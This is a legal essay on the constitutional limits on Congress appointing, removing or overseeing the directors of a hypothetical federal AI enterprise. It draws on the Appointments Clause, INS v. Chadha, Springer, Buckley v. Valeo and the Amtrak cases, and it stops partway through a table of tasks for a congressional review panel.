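# Limits on Congress Appointing or Removing the Managers of a Federal AI Enterprise

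## How federal officials are appointed and removed

The United States Constitution divides the staffing of the federal government between Congress and the President. Congress creates offices by law. The President chooses the people who fill the most important ones, and the Senate approves or rejects those choices. If the government came to own a developer of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day), this division would affect whether Congress could choose or dismiss the company's managers.

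The government owns no such developer today, but President Trump has talked about buying part of one. In June 2026 he was open to partial government ownership of AI companies (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). In the autumn he told TIME magazine that the United States might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). He ruled out nationalizing the leading companies when asked directly (Sen, *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia*). The nearest precedent is the 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel that the government took in August 2025. *Maybe I should do it* (Mint, 2026) describes that stake and a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give the government 5% of his company.

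Holdings of that size rarely let a shareholder pick the managers, so the constitutional question fully arises only with a federal AI enterprise, meaning a frontier developer that the government owns or controls, whether as an agency, a corporation or a majority shareholding. The example corporation used here is a federal AI enterprise that Congress creates by statute. A board of seven directors governs it, and a chief executive runs it from day to day. They decide its budget, computing contracts, safety rules and model releases. Members of Congress who voted to fund the corporation would want a say in those decisions, and the most direct way to get it is to pick the people who make them.

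### The Appointments Clause

The Appointments Clause, in Article II, section 2 of the Constitution, sets out who may appoint federal officers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause*, it is the exclusive means of appointing "Officers of the United States". Congress therefore cannot add a method of its own.

Under the opening words of the Appointments Clause, the President "shall nominate" officers. Alexander Hamilton wrote that in nominating, "his judgment alone would be exercised", a reading that Chief Justice John Marshall adopted in 1803 and the Supreme Court repeated in 1997, as the Heritage Foundation's *Appointments Clause* recounts. Congress can still limit whom the President may nominate, because the power to create an office includes the power to set reasonable qualifications for it. A statute could, for example, require that three of the seven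 directors have experience in machine learning.

The appointment then needs the "Advice and Consent of the Senate". Senators vote on the nominee but cannot substitute another, and the House of Representatives has no vote. Senators also use confirmation hearings to give policy direction and extract promises, and committees of both houses can later check whether the official kept them. A nominee to the example corporation's board might promise not to approve any release without outside testing. She would be under political pressure to keep that promise, but no court would enforce it.

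The delegates who wrote the Constitution considered giving Congress more power over appointments. Their draft let Congress appoint the Treasurer until September 14, 1787, when John Rutledge of South Carolina moved to strike that power so that the President would appoint the Treasurer like other officers. The motion passed 8 to 3, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Essay No. 107*.

The framers expected Senate confirmation of every officer to become inconvenient as the government grew, so the last part of the Clause contains an exception. Congress may pass a law that lets the President alone, a court or the head of a department appoint inferior officers, who are those working under a superior other than the President. A department head can be a cabinet secretary or the leadership of a freestanding part of the executive branch, including a board with several members. The list does not include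 Congress, its leaders or its committees.

### Officers and employees

The Clause applies only to officers, and most government workers are employees, not officers. The Office of Legal Counsel's *The Test for Determining “Officer” Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025), a memorandum by the Justice Department lawyers who advise the executive branch, gives two conditions for officer status. The person must hold a continuing position in the federal government and exercise "significant authority" under federal law. That phrase comes from *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 case about the Federal Election Commission.

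An employer can be part of the government even if it is a corporation. Congress declared by statute that Amtrak, the passenger railroad, was not a government agency. The Supreme Court still treated it as part of the government for constitutional purposes, because a special law had created it for public ends and the government kept permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. The example corporation easily fits that description. A private developer would be a harder case if the government bought most of its shares, since no special law created it. The Office of Legal Counsel cautioned that the Amtrak test may not suit every situation. The Court has also considered how much control the government has in practice, which would count in favour of treating a majority-owned developer as federal. A stake like the government's in Intel would fall well short of making a company federal.

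The example corporation's chief executive holds a continuing position, because the statute creates the post and its duties pass to a successor when the holder leaves. Whether she has significant authority depends on what those duties are. The Supreme Court has recognized rulemaking, enforcement and presiding over adversarial hearings as significant. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has not decided whether signing contracts for the government qualifies, although the Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2007 that it does. The status of a chief executive who only bought computing power would therefore be open to dispute. If she also issued safety rules with legal force for outside users of the models, she would be doing work the Court has already classed as an officer's. Hiring her under a contract, so that no "office" exists on paper, would probably not change this. The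 Office of Legal Counsel rejected that arrangement in its 2007 opinion, using the example of a contractor hired to supervise the Justice Department.

A staff engineer at the same corporation trains models and reports test results. Her job may be just as permanent, but she assists people who have statutory powers and has none herself. The executive branch has long classed such staff as employees, and it applies the same reasoning to the line attorneys who help senior officials conduct the government's lawsuits. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in the Supreme Court's *Lucia v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2018) that the Appointments Clause does not restrict who appoints employees.

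*Lucia* also shows that someone fairly far down an organization can be an officer. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, had accused Raymond Lucia of misleading clients about a retirement plan. One of the agency's administrative law judges, selected by agency staff rather than the commissioners, heard the case, fined Lucia and his company $300,000 and barred him from the investment industry for life. The Court held that the judge was an officer because he had a career post created by statute, took testimony and ruled on evidence much as a trial judge does, and made decisions that became final if the commissioners chose not to review them. Lucia won a new hearing before someone else. If the example corporation's statute put the engineer in charge of testing and let her block a release on her own authority, her position would be much closer to the judge's.

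Officers are either principal or inferior. Principal officers always need presidential nomination and Senate consent. An officer's rank depends on supervision, not on the importance of the work. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a panel of health experts whose recommendations decide which preventive services private insurers must cover free of charge. The Court classed the members as inferior officers because the Secretary of Health and Human Services could dismiss them at will and block their recommendations before they took effect.

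On that reasoning, the seven directors are principal officers if they answer only to the President. Congress could change this by placing the corporation under, for instance, the Secretary of Commerce and giving the Secretary power to dismiss directors and review their decisions. The Secretary could then appoint the directors if a statute allowed it. The chief executive is an inferior officer as long as the board can dismiss and overrule her. A freestanding board could probably appoint her itself, because it would count as the head of a department, while a board inside the Commerce Department would have to leave the appointment to the Secretary.

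An officer's method of appointment must be consistent with the supervision the officer receives. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), a department head had appointed patent judges as inferior officers, but no superior in the executive branch could review their rulings. The Court found these two features incompatible and struck out the bar on review. A statute that prevented the board from reviewing the chief executive's release decisions would invite the same challenge.

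### Removal

The Constitution's only express provision for removing officers is impeachment, in which the House brings charges and the Senate tries them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the delegates at the Convention did not discuss any other way to remove them. Early in the nineteenth century, courts filled part of this gap with a default rule that whoever appoints an official may also remove that official, unless a statute provides otherwise. Under that rule, a board that hires the example corporation's chief executive can also fire her. The extent of the President's own removal power is a separate dispute, which the Supreme Court reopened in June 2026.

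Judges give dismissal so much weight because the threat of it influences officials while they are still in office. In *Edmond v. United States* (1997), the Court called removal without cause a "powerful tool for control". The supervisor of the military judges in that case could not lawfully influence their individual decisions but could take them off judicial duty whenever he liked. Similarly, in the insurance case, the Secretary could ask panel members to withdraw a recommendation, and they would know that he could dismiss them if they refused. At the example corporation, directors who want a model held back for more tests need no formal power to order it, because the chief executive knows they can dismiss her. A committee of Congress would have the same influence if it held the power to dismiss her.

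### *INS v. Chadha* and the one-house veto

Instead of appointing or removing the managers, Congress might reserve a right to cancel their decisions. For half a century, it reserved such rights across the government through the legislative veto. A statute would delegate a power to an executive official and let one house, both houses or a committee overturn particular uses of that power without passing a law. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), legislative vetoes are unconstitutional.

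Jagdish Rai Chadha, born in Kenya and travelling on a British passport, came to the United States as a student in 1966 and stayed after his visa expired in 1972. The Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) began deportation proceedings. Federal immigration law let the Attorney General suspend the deportation of someone of good character who had lived in the country for seven years and would suffer extreme hardship if deported. An immigration judge found that Chadha qualified and suspended his deportation in June 1974. The suspension was then reported to Congress, because the same law let either house veto it by resolution.

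Congress did nothing for a year and a half. On December 12, 1975, a week before the deadline, a subcommittee chairman introduced a resolution against six people, including Chadha. The House passed it four days later without debate or a recorded vote, and before anyone had printed the text. The resolution did not go to the Senate or the President. The immigration judge, who had no authority to question the statute, ordered Chadha deported.

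Seven of the nine justices found the veto unconstitutional, six of them in an opinion by Chief Justice Warren Burger. Burger classed the House's resolution as legislation because it changed the legal rights and duties of people outside Congress, namely Chadha and the Attorney General, and because without the veto clause only a new law could have done that. Legislation must satisfy bicameralism and presentment, which means that both houses must pass it and then present it to the President to sign or veto. Two-thirds of each house can override his veto. James Madison had foreseen that Congress might evade presentment by calling a law a "resolution" or a "vote", and the Constitutional Convention added a clause to prevent this. A resolution that both houses pass but never present to the President is therefore also unconstitutional.

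Burger found four powers in the Constitution that one house of Congress may use alone with binding force. The House may impeach, and the Senate may try impeachments, approve or reject appointments, and approve or reject treaties. Three of these powers concern who holds federal office, but none lets either house choose or dismiss an official by simple resolution.

Two justices dissented. One of them, Byron White, defended the veto as a useful political invention. Burger was willing to concede that it was useful, but he answered that convenience cannot excuse Congress from the procedure, and that Congress must abide by a delegation until it changes the law. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result but would have decided the case on the narrower ground that the House had acted as a court by judging one man's case. He pointed out that, under the majority's reasoning, veto clauses in hundreds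 of statutes would apparently be invalid.

His broad reading of Chadha seems right, and it rules out committee vetoes. Suppose the example corporation must report every large computing contract to a House committee, which may cancel the contract within thirty days. A cancellation would change the rights of the corporation and its supplier, yet neither the full House nor the Senate would vote on it, and it would not go to the President for signature. If the full House could not overturn the suspension of Chadha's deportation this way, a committee cannot cancel a contract. Congress would have to pass a law, and if the President favoured the contract, it would probably need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

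The remedy in *Chadha* made matters worse for Congress because the justices struck the veto from the statute but left the Attorney General's power to suspend deportations in place. If a court did the same with the example corporation's statute, the directors would keep their authority over contracts and the committee would lose its check on them.

Congress has tried in three other ways to keep control over the officials who make decisions. It has appointed some of an agency's members itself, as if congressional leaders filled two of the seven seats on the example corporation's board. It has kept a power to remove an official by means other than impeachment. It has also put its own members on a board that supervises the managers and can veto their decisions.

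## Springer v. Philippine Islands: legislators voting a government company's shares

A government that owns a company can control it by voting its shares to elect the directors. If Congress gave that vote to its own leaders, they could pick the managers without passing a law or confirming anyone. The Philippine legislature did this a century ago, when the islands were an American possession. The directors its leaders elected lost their seats when the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them in *Springer v. Government of Philippine Islands* (1928). The case remains the closest precedent for members of Congress voting the stock of a federal AI enterprise.

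### The disputed election

The Philippine legislature created the National Coal Company in 1917. Its charter directed the Governor-General, the American official who headed the islands' government, to buy at least 51% of the stock for the government. The government ended up with more than 99% of the 30,000 shares, and private individuals held only 19, according to the Philippine Supreme Court's opinion in the case, *The Government of the Philippine Islands vs. Milton E. Springer* (Malcolm, 1927).

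The charter gave the vote on the government's shares to a committee made up of the Governor-General and the presiding officers of the legislature's two houses. The two presiding officers could outvote the Governor-General, and their houses had elected them and could replace them at will.

The legislature gave its leaders the same power in at least five other companies. One was the Philippine National Bank, where the government held 97,332 of 100,000 shares. The Governor-General had originally voted the bank's shares alone and appointed its president. Later acts took both powers away from him and also required the new voting board to approve the hiring, dismissal and salary of the bank's general manager. The U.S. Solicitor General told the justices that the legislature was systematically taking over the islands' state companies, and they thought the evidence supported him.

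In November 1926 the Governor-General announced that he alone would vote the shares, because government lawyers had advised him that the committee was unlawful. The coal company's shareholders were due to elect directors on the afternoon of December 6. At 2:30 the two presiding officers met without the Governor-General and chose five candidates. At 3:00 they and his representative both tried to vote the same shares. Their lists shared two of five names. The chair counted the legislators' ballot, and the new directors immediately met to elect the company's officers.

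The Philippine government sued Milton Springer, Dalmacio Costas and Anselmo Hilario, the three directors whom only the legislators had supported, in quo warranto, an action in which a court decides whether someone has a legal right to the post he occupies. The Philippine Supreme Court ruled against the three men in April 1927. The U.S. Supreme Court heard their case together with a similar one about the bank's directors and upheld both judgments on May 14, 1928.

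### Why the majority called the vote executive

John W. Davis, the directors' lawyer, relied partly on Article IV of the Constitution, which lets Congress make rules for federal property. He argued that executive officials who look after that property only carry out Congress's instructions. Voting the government's shares was, in his view, part of looking after public property, so it belonged to the legislature, which could give the job to its own officers.

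Justice George Sutherland began his majority opinion with the Organic Act, the 1916 act of Congress that served as the islands' constitution. The act set up legislative, executive and judicial departments, and Sutherland inferred that none of them could use another's powers unless there was an express exception or the power was closely connected to its own work. On this view, a legislature makes laws but does not enforce them or appoint the people who do.

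Sutherland then concluded that the vote must be executive, because electing a coal company's directors did not help the legislature make laws and was plainly not the work of a court. He did not think it mattered whether the government was governing or running a business, because it was handling public property either way. He wrote that a legislature had to deal with such property "by making rules, and not by executing them", and that appointing managers was "essentially an executive act".

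Sutherland treated the arrangement as an indirect appointment, even though the legislature could argue that it had only given an extra duty to two existing offices. Each house, by electing its presiding officer, also chose who would vote the shares. Sutherland found that the committee members were at least public agents doing executive work, which was enough to put their selection beyond the legislature's power, so he did not decide whether they were public officers in the strict sense.

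Davis also pointed to the Smithsonian Institution, because Congress had put senators and representatives on its governing board. Sutherland answered that there were only a few such bodies and that none had shares. When Congress created companies with stock, it generally had an executive official vote the government's shares and had never given the vote to one of its own members.

### Holmes's dissent

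Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, joined by Justice Louis Brandeis, did not believe anyone could sort government work so neatly. He wrote that judges make law whenever they choose between competing principles, and that the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads, issued regulations, ordered compensation and enforced safety statutes. He denied that the branches were "watertight compartments" or that the Constitution required them to be.

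Applying this to the coal company, he argued that mining coal was a private business and stayed private even if the government bought the stock. Voting the stock was therefore not an executive function of the government. It was one of the many remaining matters that the legislature could arrange as it liked. He thought the legislature could even have handed the shares to private citizens whose only duties were to keep the government informed and pass on the dividends.

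Holmes identified the weakest step in Sutherland's argument, the inference that a task must be executive if it is neither legislative nor judicial. That inference fails if some tasks belong to no branch in particular. But Holmes's own conclusion depended on the company having no governmental work to do. The example corporation would issue safety rules that legally bind outside users of its models, so even a judge who accepted Holmes's view could hardly treat the choice of its directors as private business.

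### How far the ruling binds Congress

The Organic Act contained a sentence, absent from the United States Constitution, that required all executive functions to be directly under the Governor-General or in a department he controlled. Justice James McReynolds, in a separate opinion, thought this sentence might be enough to invalidate the voting committee. He objected that the majority had gone much further than the case needed and noted that the reason for the sentence did not apply to the federal government. On a narrow reading, then, *Springer* is only a decision about a colonial statute.

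Sutherland plainly meant his reasoning to apply to Congress as well. He presented the separation of powers as a general rule of American constitutions, and he wrote that the Smithsonian example would not justify Congress in passing a law like the Philippine one. These remarks did not bind later courts, because no such act of Congress was before the Court.

The Supreme Court later treated *Springer* as closely on point in *Buckley v. Valeo*, when it considered whether Congress could appoint some members of the Federal Election Commission. In a 1991 case about nine members of Congress who could veto decisions of the authority running two Washington airports, Justice John Paul Stevens cited *Springer* to illustrate the rule that Congress may not give executive power to its own members. Both decisions invalidated parts of federal statutes under the Constitution, so a Speaker of the House would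 be unlikely to succeed today by arguing that *Springer* applies only to the Philippines.

### Whether incorporation avoids the problem

Davis also argued that a company is legally separate from the government even when the government owns it, so its directors are not public officials. The majority did not need to resolve this argument. If he were right, Congress might avoid the Appointments Clause by turning an agency into a corporation.

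The Supreme Court addressed the corporate form in a dispute over a billboard. Michael Lebron, an artist, made a photomontage attacking the beer company Coors for its conservative politics and its involvement in Central America. Amtrak refused to display it in New York's Penn Station, and Lebron sued under the First Amendment, which protects free speech against the government but not against private companies. In its defense, Amtrak cited the statute declaring that it was not a government agency.

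Justice Antonin Scalia rejected that defence in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp* (1995). He set out conditions under which a corporation counts as part of the government for First Amendment purposes:

- The government created it by special law. Congress did this for Amtrak in 1970.
- It exists to further governmental objectives. Amtrak's was to preserve passenger rail service. The example corporation would meet this condition if, for instance, its statute told it to build models for federal agencies and set safety rules.
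- The government keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of the directors. Scalia stressed that the government controlled Amtrak as a policymaker and not as a creditor. Control that ended when a company repaid a federal loan would therefore be a poor fit.

Letting the Speaker elect some of the example corporation's directors would not make it more private, because the Speaker is also part of the government. Scalia was concerned that the government could otherwise escape its constitutional duties simply by setting up a corporation.

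*Lebron* was about individual rights and left some doubt about whether the same approach applied to the division of power among the branches. The Court settled that question twenty years later. In 2008 Congress had told Amtrak and a federal agency to write joint standards for the punctuality of passenger trains. Amtrak runs mostly on tracks that freight railroads own, and a freight railroad that caused delays could have to pay damages. The freight companies sued, arguing that Amtrak was private and that Congress cannot give regulatory power to a private company. A federal appeals court agreed, largely because the statute called Amtrak private.

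The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015) reversed that conclusion. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that practical control matters more than Congress's label. The Secretary of Transportation held most of Amtrak's common stock and all of its preferred stock. The President appointed seven of the nine directors with Senate consent, and the executive branch believed he could dismiss them at will. Congress had set some of Amtrak's routes and purchasing rules and had given it more than $41 billion in subsidies over 43 years. Kennedy concluded that Amtrak acted as part of the government when it helped write the standards and therefore had to comply with the separation of powers.

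Kennedy's wider range of evidence matters most for a private developer whose shares the government bought, because *Lebron*'s first condition would exclude such a company. A court might well treat the developer as federal if the government controlled its board, paid most of its costs and directed its research. This is uncertain because Amtrak had a special founding law as well as all these other ties, and Kennedy did not say how much weight each one carried.

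### Justice Alito on Amtrak's board

The majority sent the remaining questions, including those about appointments, back to the appeals court. Justice Samuel Alito joined the majority opinion in full but wrote separately that if Amtrak is part of the government, the people who run it must meet the constitutional requirements for officers, such as taking an oath to support the Constitution and receiving a commission from the President. The freight companies claimed that Amtrak's directors did not take this oath, and the government's lawyers had not responded to that claim.

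Alito was more troubled by the position of Amtrak's president, who sat on the board but was chosen by its other eight members. Alito thought every member of a board that heads an agency must be a principal officer, because any one of them might cast the deciding vote. The government argued that Amtrak's president was an inferior officer because the other directors could dismiss him. Alito replied that if the president could break a tie, the directors who agreed with him would have no reason to remove him.

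Alito doubted that Amtrak's board could appoint the company's president, even if the president was an inferior officer. Congress may give that power to the head of a department, but Alito was not sure that Amtrak was a department. It might be subordinate to the Department of Transportation or to the federal board that settles railroad disputes.

No other justice joined this opinion, so it is not binding, but it does suggest an easy precaution for the example corporation. The board can hire the chief executive and give her a seat at its meetings, but she should not have a vote. If Congress wants her to vote, it would be safer to have the President nominate her and the Senate confirm her.

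### The Speaker as a shareholder

Suppose the federal government owns all 100 shares of the example corporation. Its statute lets the Speaker of the House vote 30 of them and the Secretary of Commerce vote the other 70. Under ordinary majority voting, the Secretary could win all seven board seats, so Congress adopts cumulative voting. Each share carries seven votes, one for each seat, and a shareholder may give them all to a few candidates. The Speaker has 210 votes and gives 105 to each of two candidates. To keep either of them off the board, the Secretary would have to give more than 105 votes to each of six rivals. That would take over 630 votes, and the Secretary has only 490, so the Speaker is certain to choose two directors.

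The Speaker controls less than a third of the stock, whereas the Philippine legislators had a majority on the voting committee, but that difference is unlikely to help defenders of this plan. Sutherland wrote that a legislature could not appoint managers "directly or through any of its members", and he did not limit this to cases where the members had the deciding vote. The Speaker would still choose two of the seven directors.

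Calling the corporation private would not make the plan constitutional either, because the courts would disregard the label, as they did with Amtrak, and would have to apply the Appointments Clause to the directors. The Clause does not allow principal officers to be chosen by shareholder vote, and that includes the Secretary's vote of 70 shares. The Secretary could choose directors by voting the stock only if the statute made them inferior officers under the Secretary's supervision, and the Secretary would then have to vote all 100 shares.

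The result for the Speaker is much the same if the government buys a small stake in an existing developer. The company would remain private under *Lebron*, and its directors would not be federal officers, but the shares would still be government property. Sutherland's rule was about who may manage government property, so it would stop the Speaker from voting a 10% stake, or the 50% holding that a 2026 bill proposes for large AI companies. Holmes's dissent would help the Speaker most with the small stake, because the company's work really would be private, but a lower court could not follow a dissent over the majority.

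Congress could still tell the Secretary by law how to use the shares. For example, it could require the Secretary to vote only for candidates with machine learning experience, or against any charter change that weakened outside testing. In Sutherland's terms, Congress would be making rules for public property, and the Secretary would be carrying them out.

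## Buckley v. Valeo: managers appointed by Congress

Congress can write a statute under which its own leaders appoint the people who run a federal body, even without holding shares in it. It did this in 1974 with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the limits on money in federal campaigns. The Supreme Court's *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), famous for its rulings on campaign money and free speech, also addressed the appointment of the Commission's members. The Court held that people whom Congress appoints may gather and publish information but may not carry out the law.

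### Who chose the commissioners

The Commission had six voting members and two nonvoting members. The Speaker of the House appointed two of the voting members, and the President pro tempore of the Senate, who presides when the Vice President is away, appointed two more. Both acted on recommendations from the majority and minority leaders of their own house. The President appointed the last two. None of the three could choose both appointees from the same party. Majorities of both houses had to confirm all six, including the President's two. The nonvoting members were the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, who run the administration of the two houses.

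The members wrote rules on campaign finance, decided which candidates qualified for public money, and could sue violators without asking the Attorney General. They could temporarily bar a person who failed to file a required report from running for federal office. They also gave advisory opinions, and the statute presumed that anyone who followed one in good faith was obeying the law.

Senator James Buckley of New York, former senator Eugene McCarthy and several others sued in January 1975. Francis Valeo, the first defendant, was Secretary of the Senate and therefore one of the Commission's two nonvoting members. According to the FEC's case summary, *Buckley v. Valeo*, a federal appeals court upheld the method of appointment that August. The court also thought it too early to rule on most of the Commission's powers, because no concrete dispute had arisen over them.

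The Supreme Court disagreed on both points in January 1976. The Commission had already begun to issue rules and was almost certain to use its other powers soon, so the justices saw no reason to wait. Under that reasoning, a company that needed permission to use the example corporation's models could probably challenge a congressionally appointed board before the board ruled on the company's application.

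### Why the appointments were invalid

The challengers argued that commissioners who execute the law are officers and must be selected under the Appointments Clause, so Congress could not give an officer's powers to commissioners it chose itself. The appeals court had dismissed this argument as "strikingly syllogistic", but the Supreme Court accepted it.

The Supreme Court reasoned that the commissioners were officers because they exercised significant authority under federal law. Earlier cases had classed a first-class postmaster and the clerk of a trial court as inferior officers, so people who wrote national election rules were surely at least that. The Court added in a footnote that the commissioners were not mere employees, because they served a term fixed by statute and no one in any branch could direct them.

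The Speaker or the President pro tempore appointed four of the six. Those appointments could be valid only if the two leaders counted as "Heads of Departments", who may appoint inferior officers. The Court gave two reasons why they did not. The phrase appears next to "Courts of Law" in the Clause, which suggests that it means departments in or connected with the executive branch. The drafters also named the courts expressly, and would have named Congress too if they had meant to include it.

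The President's two choices were also invalid because they required House confirmation, and the Appointments Clause gives the power to confirm to the Senate alone. House members who vote to fund a federal AI enterprise may well ask to confirm its directors. A statute that gave the House a binding vote on them would be unconstitutional even if the President nominated all seven.

The Commission's lawyers replied that the framers never meant to put Congress below the other branches, so the Clause must somehow allow congressional appointments. The Court concluded from the records of the Constitutional Convention that it did not. A draft of August 1787 let the Senate appoint ambassadors and Supreme Court judges, and the final text reduced its role to approving the President's nominees. Roger Sherman of Connecticut proposed letting Congress provide by law for other ways of appointing officers.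 His proposal would have authorized the 1974 scheme, but the delegates rejected it, nine states to one.

At the Constitutional Convention, George Mason argued that if the money in the Treasury belonged to the people, their representatives should appoint its keeper. A member of Congress could make the same argument about a government-owned AI developer built with public funds. But the Convention eventually gave the President the power to appoint the Treasurer.

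### Congress's case for an exception

The Commission's defenders also relied on Congress's power to choose its own staff. The Court agreed that Congress has this power. The Constitution provides for a Speaker and a President pro tempore, and each house elects officials such as the Clerk under its own rules. But the power to choose people for legislative work does not let those people appoint others to administer a statute.

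The defenders then argued that elections were special because Article I of the Constitution lets Congress regulate congressional elections and makes each house the judge of its own members' elections. The Court answered that Congress has full authority in every field where it may legislate, but always subject to the Constitution's other limits. It called "novel" the idea that a power to regulate a subject includes a power to appoint the regulators. It added that each house performs a judicial task when it judges its own disputed seats, and that this task does not enlarge Congress's power to legislate. By the same reasoning, Congress's authority to fund and regulate AI would not let it appoint the example corporation's directors.

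Defenders of the arrangement also argued that commissioners chosen only by the President would police the President's own re-election campaign. The justices found this fear reasonable but pointed out that anyone running against a sitting member of Congress had just as much reason to fear commissioners loyal to Congress. They thought neither fear justified departing from the Constitution's text. People will raise a similar worry about a federal AI enterprise, since a President who picks every director might use its models for political advantage. That danger is real, but *Buckley* does not let Congress address it by appointing directors itself.

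The last argument rested on the Necessary and Proper Clause, which lets Congress pass the laws it needs to carry out its powers. The Court accepted that the clause gives Congress broad authority to create offices and commissions, but held that Congress may not use it to give itself the power to appoint the officers who fill them. The Court compared this to the rule that Congress may not pass a bill of attainder, a law that punishes particular people without a trial, merely because it finds one necessary. An argument from urgency, for example that Congress must place people inside an AI developer before a dangerous release, would probably fail for the same reason.

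### Which powers the commissioners kept

The Court left the Commission in existence and asked which of its powers the sitting members could still use.

The commissioners could go on collecting reports, publishing them and investigating, because Congress could have given the same work to one of its committees. To explain why this work belongs to a legislature, the Court quoted a 1927 decision, *McGrain v. Daugherty*. Lawmakers need facts about the conditions they want to change, and they need some way to compel people to provide them, because people do not always volunteer those facts or give them accurately.

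The Court, however, could not regard the decision to bring an enforcement suit as help for Congress in making laws. It described a lawsuit as the ultimate remedy for a breach of the law, and the Constitution makes it the President's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed.

The Court also held that only properly appointed officers could make the Commission's rules, issue its advisory opinions, and decide who was eligible for public money or for office. It conceded that this work was closer to legislating and judging than to enforcement. But independent agencies and executive departments usually do such work, and each task was a significant duty performed under a public law, rather than merely a way of helping Congress to legislate.

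These results follow from a general test. A congressional appointee may help with work that Congress could do by itself, or do work far enough removed from administering and enforcing the law that it does not require an officer. The second category is vague, and the Court gave no example of it, so a lawyer drafting a statute for the example corporation would be wise to rely only on the first.

### The stay and the Commission's past decisions

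The Commission had been at work for months, and a presidential campaign was under way. The Court treated all of the Commission's past actions as valid, just as it had earlier treated laws passed by legislators elected from unconstitutionally drawn districts. It also delayed its judgment for up to thirty days so that Congress could rebuild the Commission without interrupting enforcement.

Congress took longer than that. According to the FEC, the Court extended the delay to March 22, 1976, and the Commission's executive powers lapsed the next day. They returned on May 21, when the President reappointed the commissioners under a new law. For almost two months during the presidential primaries, the Commission could not rule on any candidate's eligibility for public money or take a violator to court.

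A similar gap could do more harm at the example corporation. If a court found its directors improperly appointed and Congress was slow to replace them, there might be nobody with the authority to withdraw a faulty model or tighten a safety rule. Congress also cannot count on a court to leave past decisions alone. Raymond Lucia, an investment adviser, won a new hearing in 2018 because the judge who heard his case had been improperly appointed.

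### *FEC v. NRA Political Victory Fund*: members without a vote

The 1976 law had the President appoint all six voting commissioners with the Senate's consent, no more than three from one party. It left the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House in their non-voting seats. *Buckley* had mentioned these two officials without deciding whether they could lawfully serve, and no court threw out a case because of their presence until 1993.

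That case began in 1988, when the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, paid for two fund-raising letters sent by the NRA's political action committee, a fund that spends money on elections. The committee repaid the cost, $415,744.72, but then ran short of money before the November vote, so the lobbying arm sent the same sum back. The Commission treated this payment as an illegal corporate contribution and sued. A trial court imposed a penalty equal to what the Commission had spent on the investigation and lawsuit.

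The D.C. Circuit appeals court reversed without deciding whether the payment was illegal. Judge Laurence Silberman (1993), in *Federal Election Com'n v. NRA Political Victory Fund*, held that Congress had exceeded its legislative authority by placing its agents on the Commission, so the Commission had no power to bring the suit.

Lawrence Noble, the Commission's lawyer, argued to the Supreme Court the following year that the two officials were harmless because six voting members made every decision, and the President had appointed all six with the Senate's consent. The trial judge had refused to consider the NRA's objection because the NRA had not claimed that the Commission would have treated it any differently without the two officials. Silberman replied that people pursued by an unlawfully constituted agency do not have to show that a lawful one would have treated them better.

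Judge James Buckley, the former senator who had brought the 1976 case, quoted Silberman's answer on influence in a later opinion of the same court, *Hechinger v. Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority* (1994). Silberman's court could not conceive why Congress would want its officials on the Commission except to exercise some influence. Even if the officials never spoke, their "mere presence" would convey a "tacit message" to the commissioners. Advice implies influence, and Congress must confine its influence to its legislative role.

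One weakness in this reasoning is that Congress already influences agencies through hearings, letters and budgets. A commissioner who worries about next year's funding will do so whether or not the Clerk attends meetings. Silberman's court pointed to no vote that the two officials had changed. But hardly anyone could prove that a silent colleague had changed a vote, so requiring proof would make such seats almost impossible to challenge. A committee that questions a decision from outside also differs from a congressional official who belongs to the body making it.

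The Supreme Court agreed to review the ruling but did not decide this question. The Commission had asked for review in its own name in January 1994, without permission from the Solicitor General, who normally represents the government before the Court. Chief Justice William Rehnquist (1994) wrote in *Federal Election Commission v. NRA* that the Commission had no authority to do so, and that the Solicitor General had tried to authorize the request after the deadline. The Court therefore dismissed the case, by a vote of 7 to 1 according to Ballotpedia's *Federal Election Commission v. NRA Political Victory Fund et al*.

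Silberman's ruling survived, but it binds only the courts of the District of Columbia Circuit. The Supreme Court might still decide that a silent member does no constitutional harm. The Los Angeles Times' *Court Rules FEC Invalid Because 2 Members Are Tied to Congress* reported that the appeals judges had suggested that Congress amend the law to remove the two officials. The FEC immediately began to meet without them rather than wait for an amendment.

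In *Hechinger*, the same appeals court applied the ruling to a review board whose members could attend the meetings of an airport authority's directors, speak there and force items onto the agenda, but not vote. These powers were among several reasons the court found the board unlawful, as was the selection of its members from congressional lists. In 1995 the Office of Legal Counsel advised that Congress could not put one of its members or agents on an arbitration panel, even without a vote. The Office would probably also object to a congressional seat on the example corporation's board.

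Suppose the statute nevertheless gives a House committee's staff director a permanent, non-voting seat on that board, where she takes notes and says nothing. When the directors discuss whether to release a model, they know she works for the committee that reviews their budget. Her seat would be unlawful in the District of Columbia Circuit. If Congress called her an observer instead of a member, a court could in principle distinguish her from the Secretary and the Clerk, who were full members of the Commission. I doubt the label would help much, because that circuit objected to the presence of Congress's agents while officials decide.

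The committee can learn most of what happens at board meetings without having someone there. Congress can require the board to send the committee minutes, test results and written reasons after each meeting, and the committee can then call the directors to a hearing. The committee would lose the chance to influence the discussion before the vote, but the appeals court thought Congress should not have that influence.

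### Eight tasks at the example corporation

Suppose Congress gives up on board seats and creates a separate review panel. The Speaker and the Senate majority leader appoint its six members. The panel has its own offices and staff and takes no part in the board's meetings. Congress is considering eight tasks for it.

| Task | Can the panel do it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a study of a new model's risks | Yes | A committee of Congress could publish the same study. |
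| Audit the corporation's safety-test records | Yes | The election commissioners kept their auditing powers. |
| Question the chief executive under oath about an accident | Yes | Congress may compel people to give it information it needs for legislation. |
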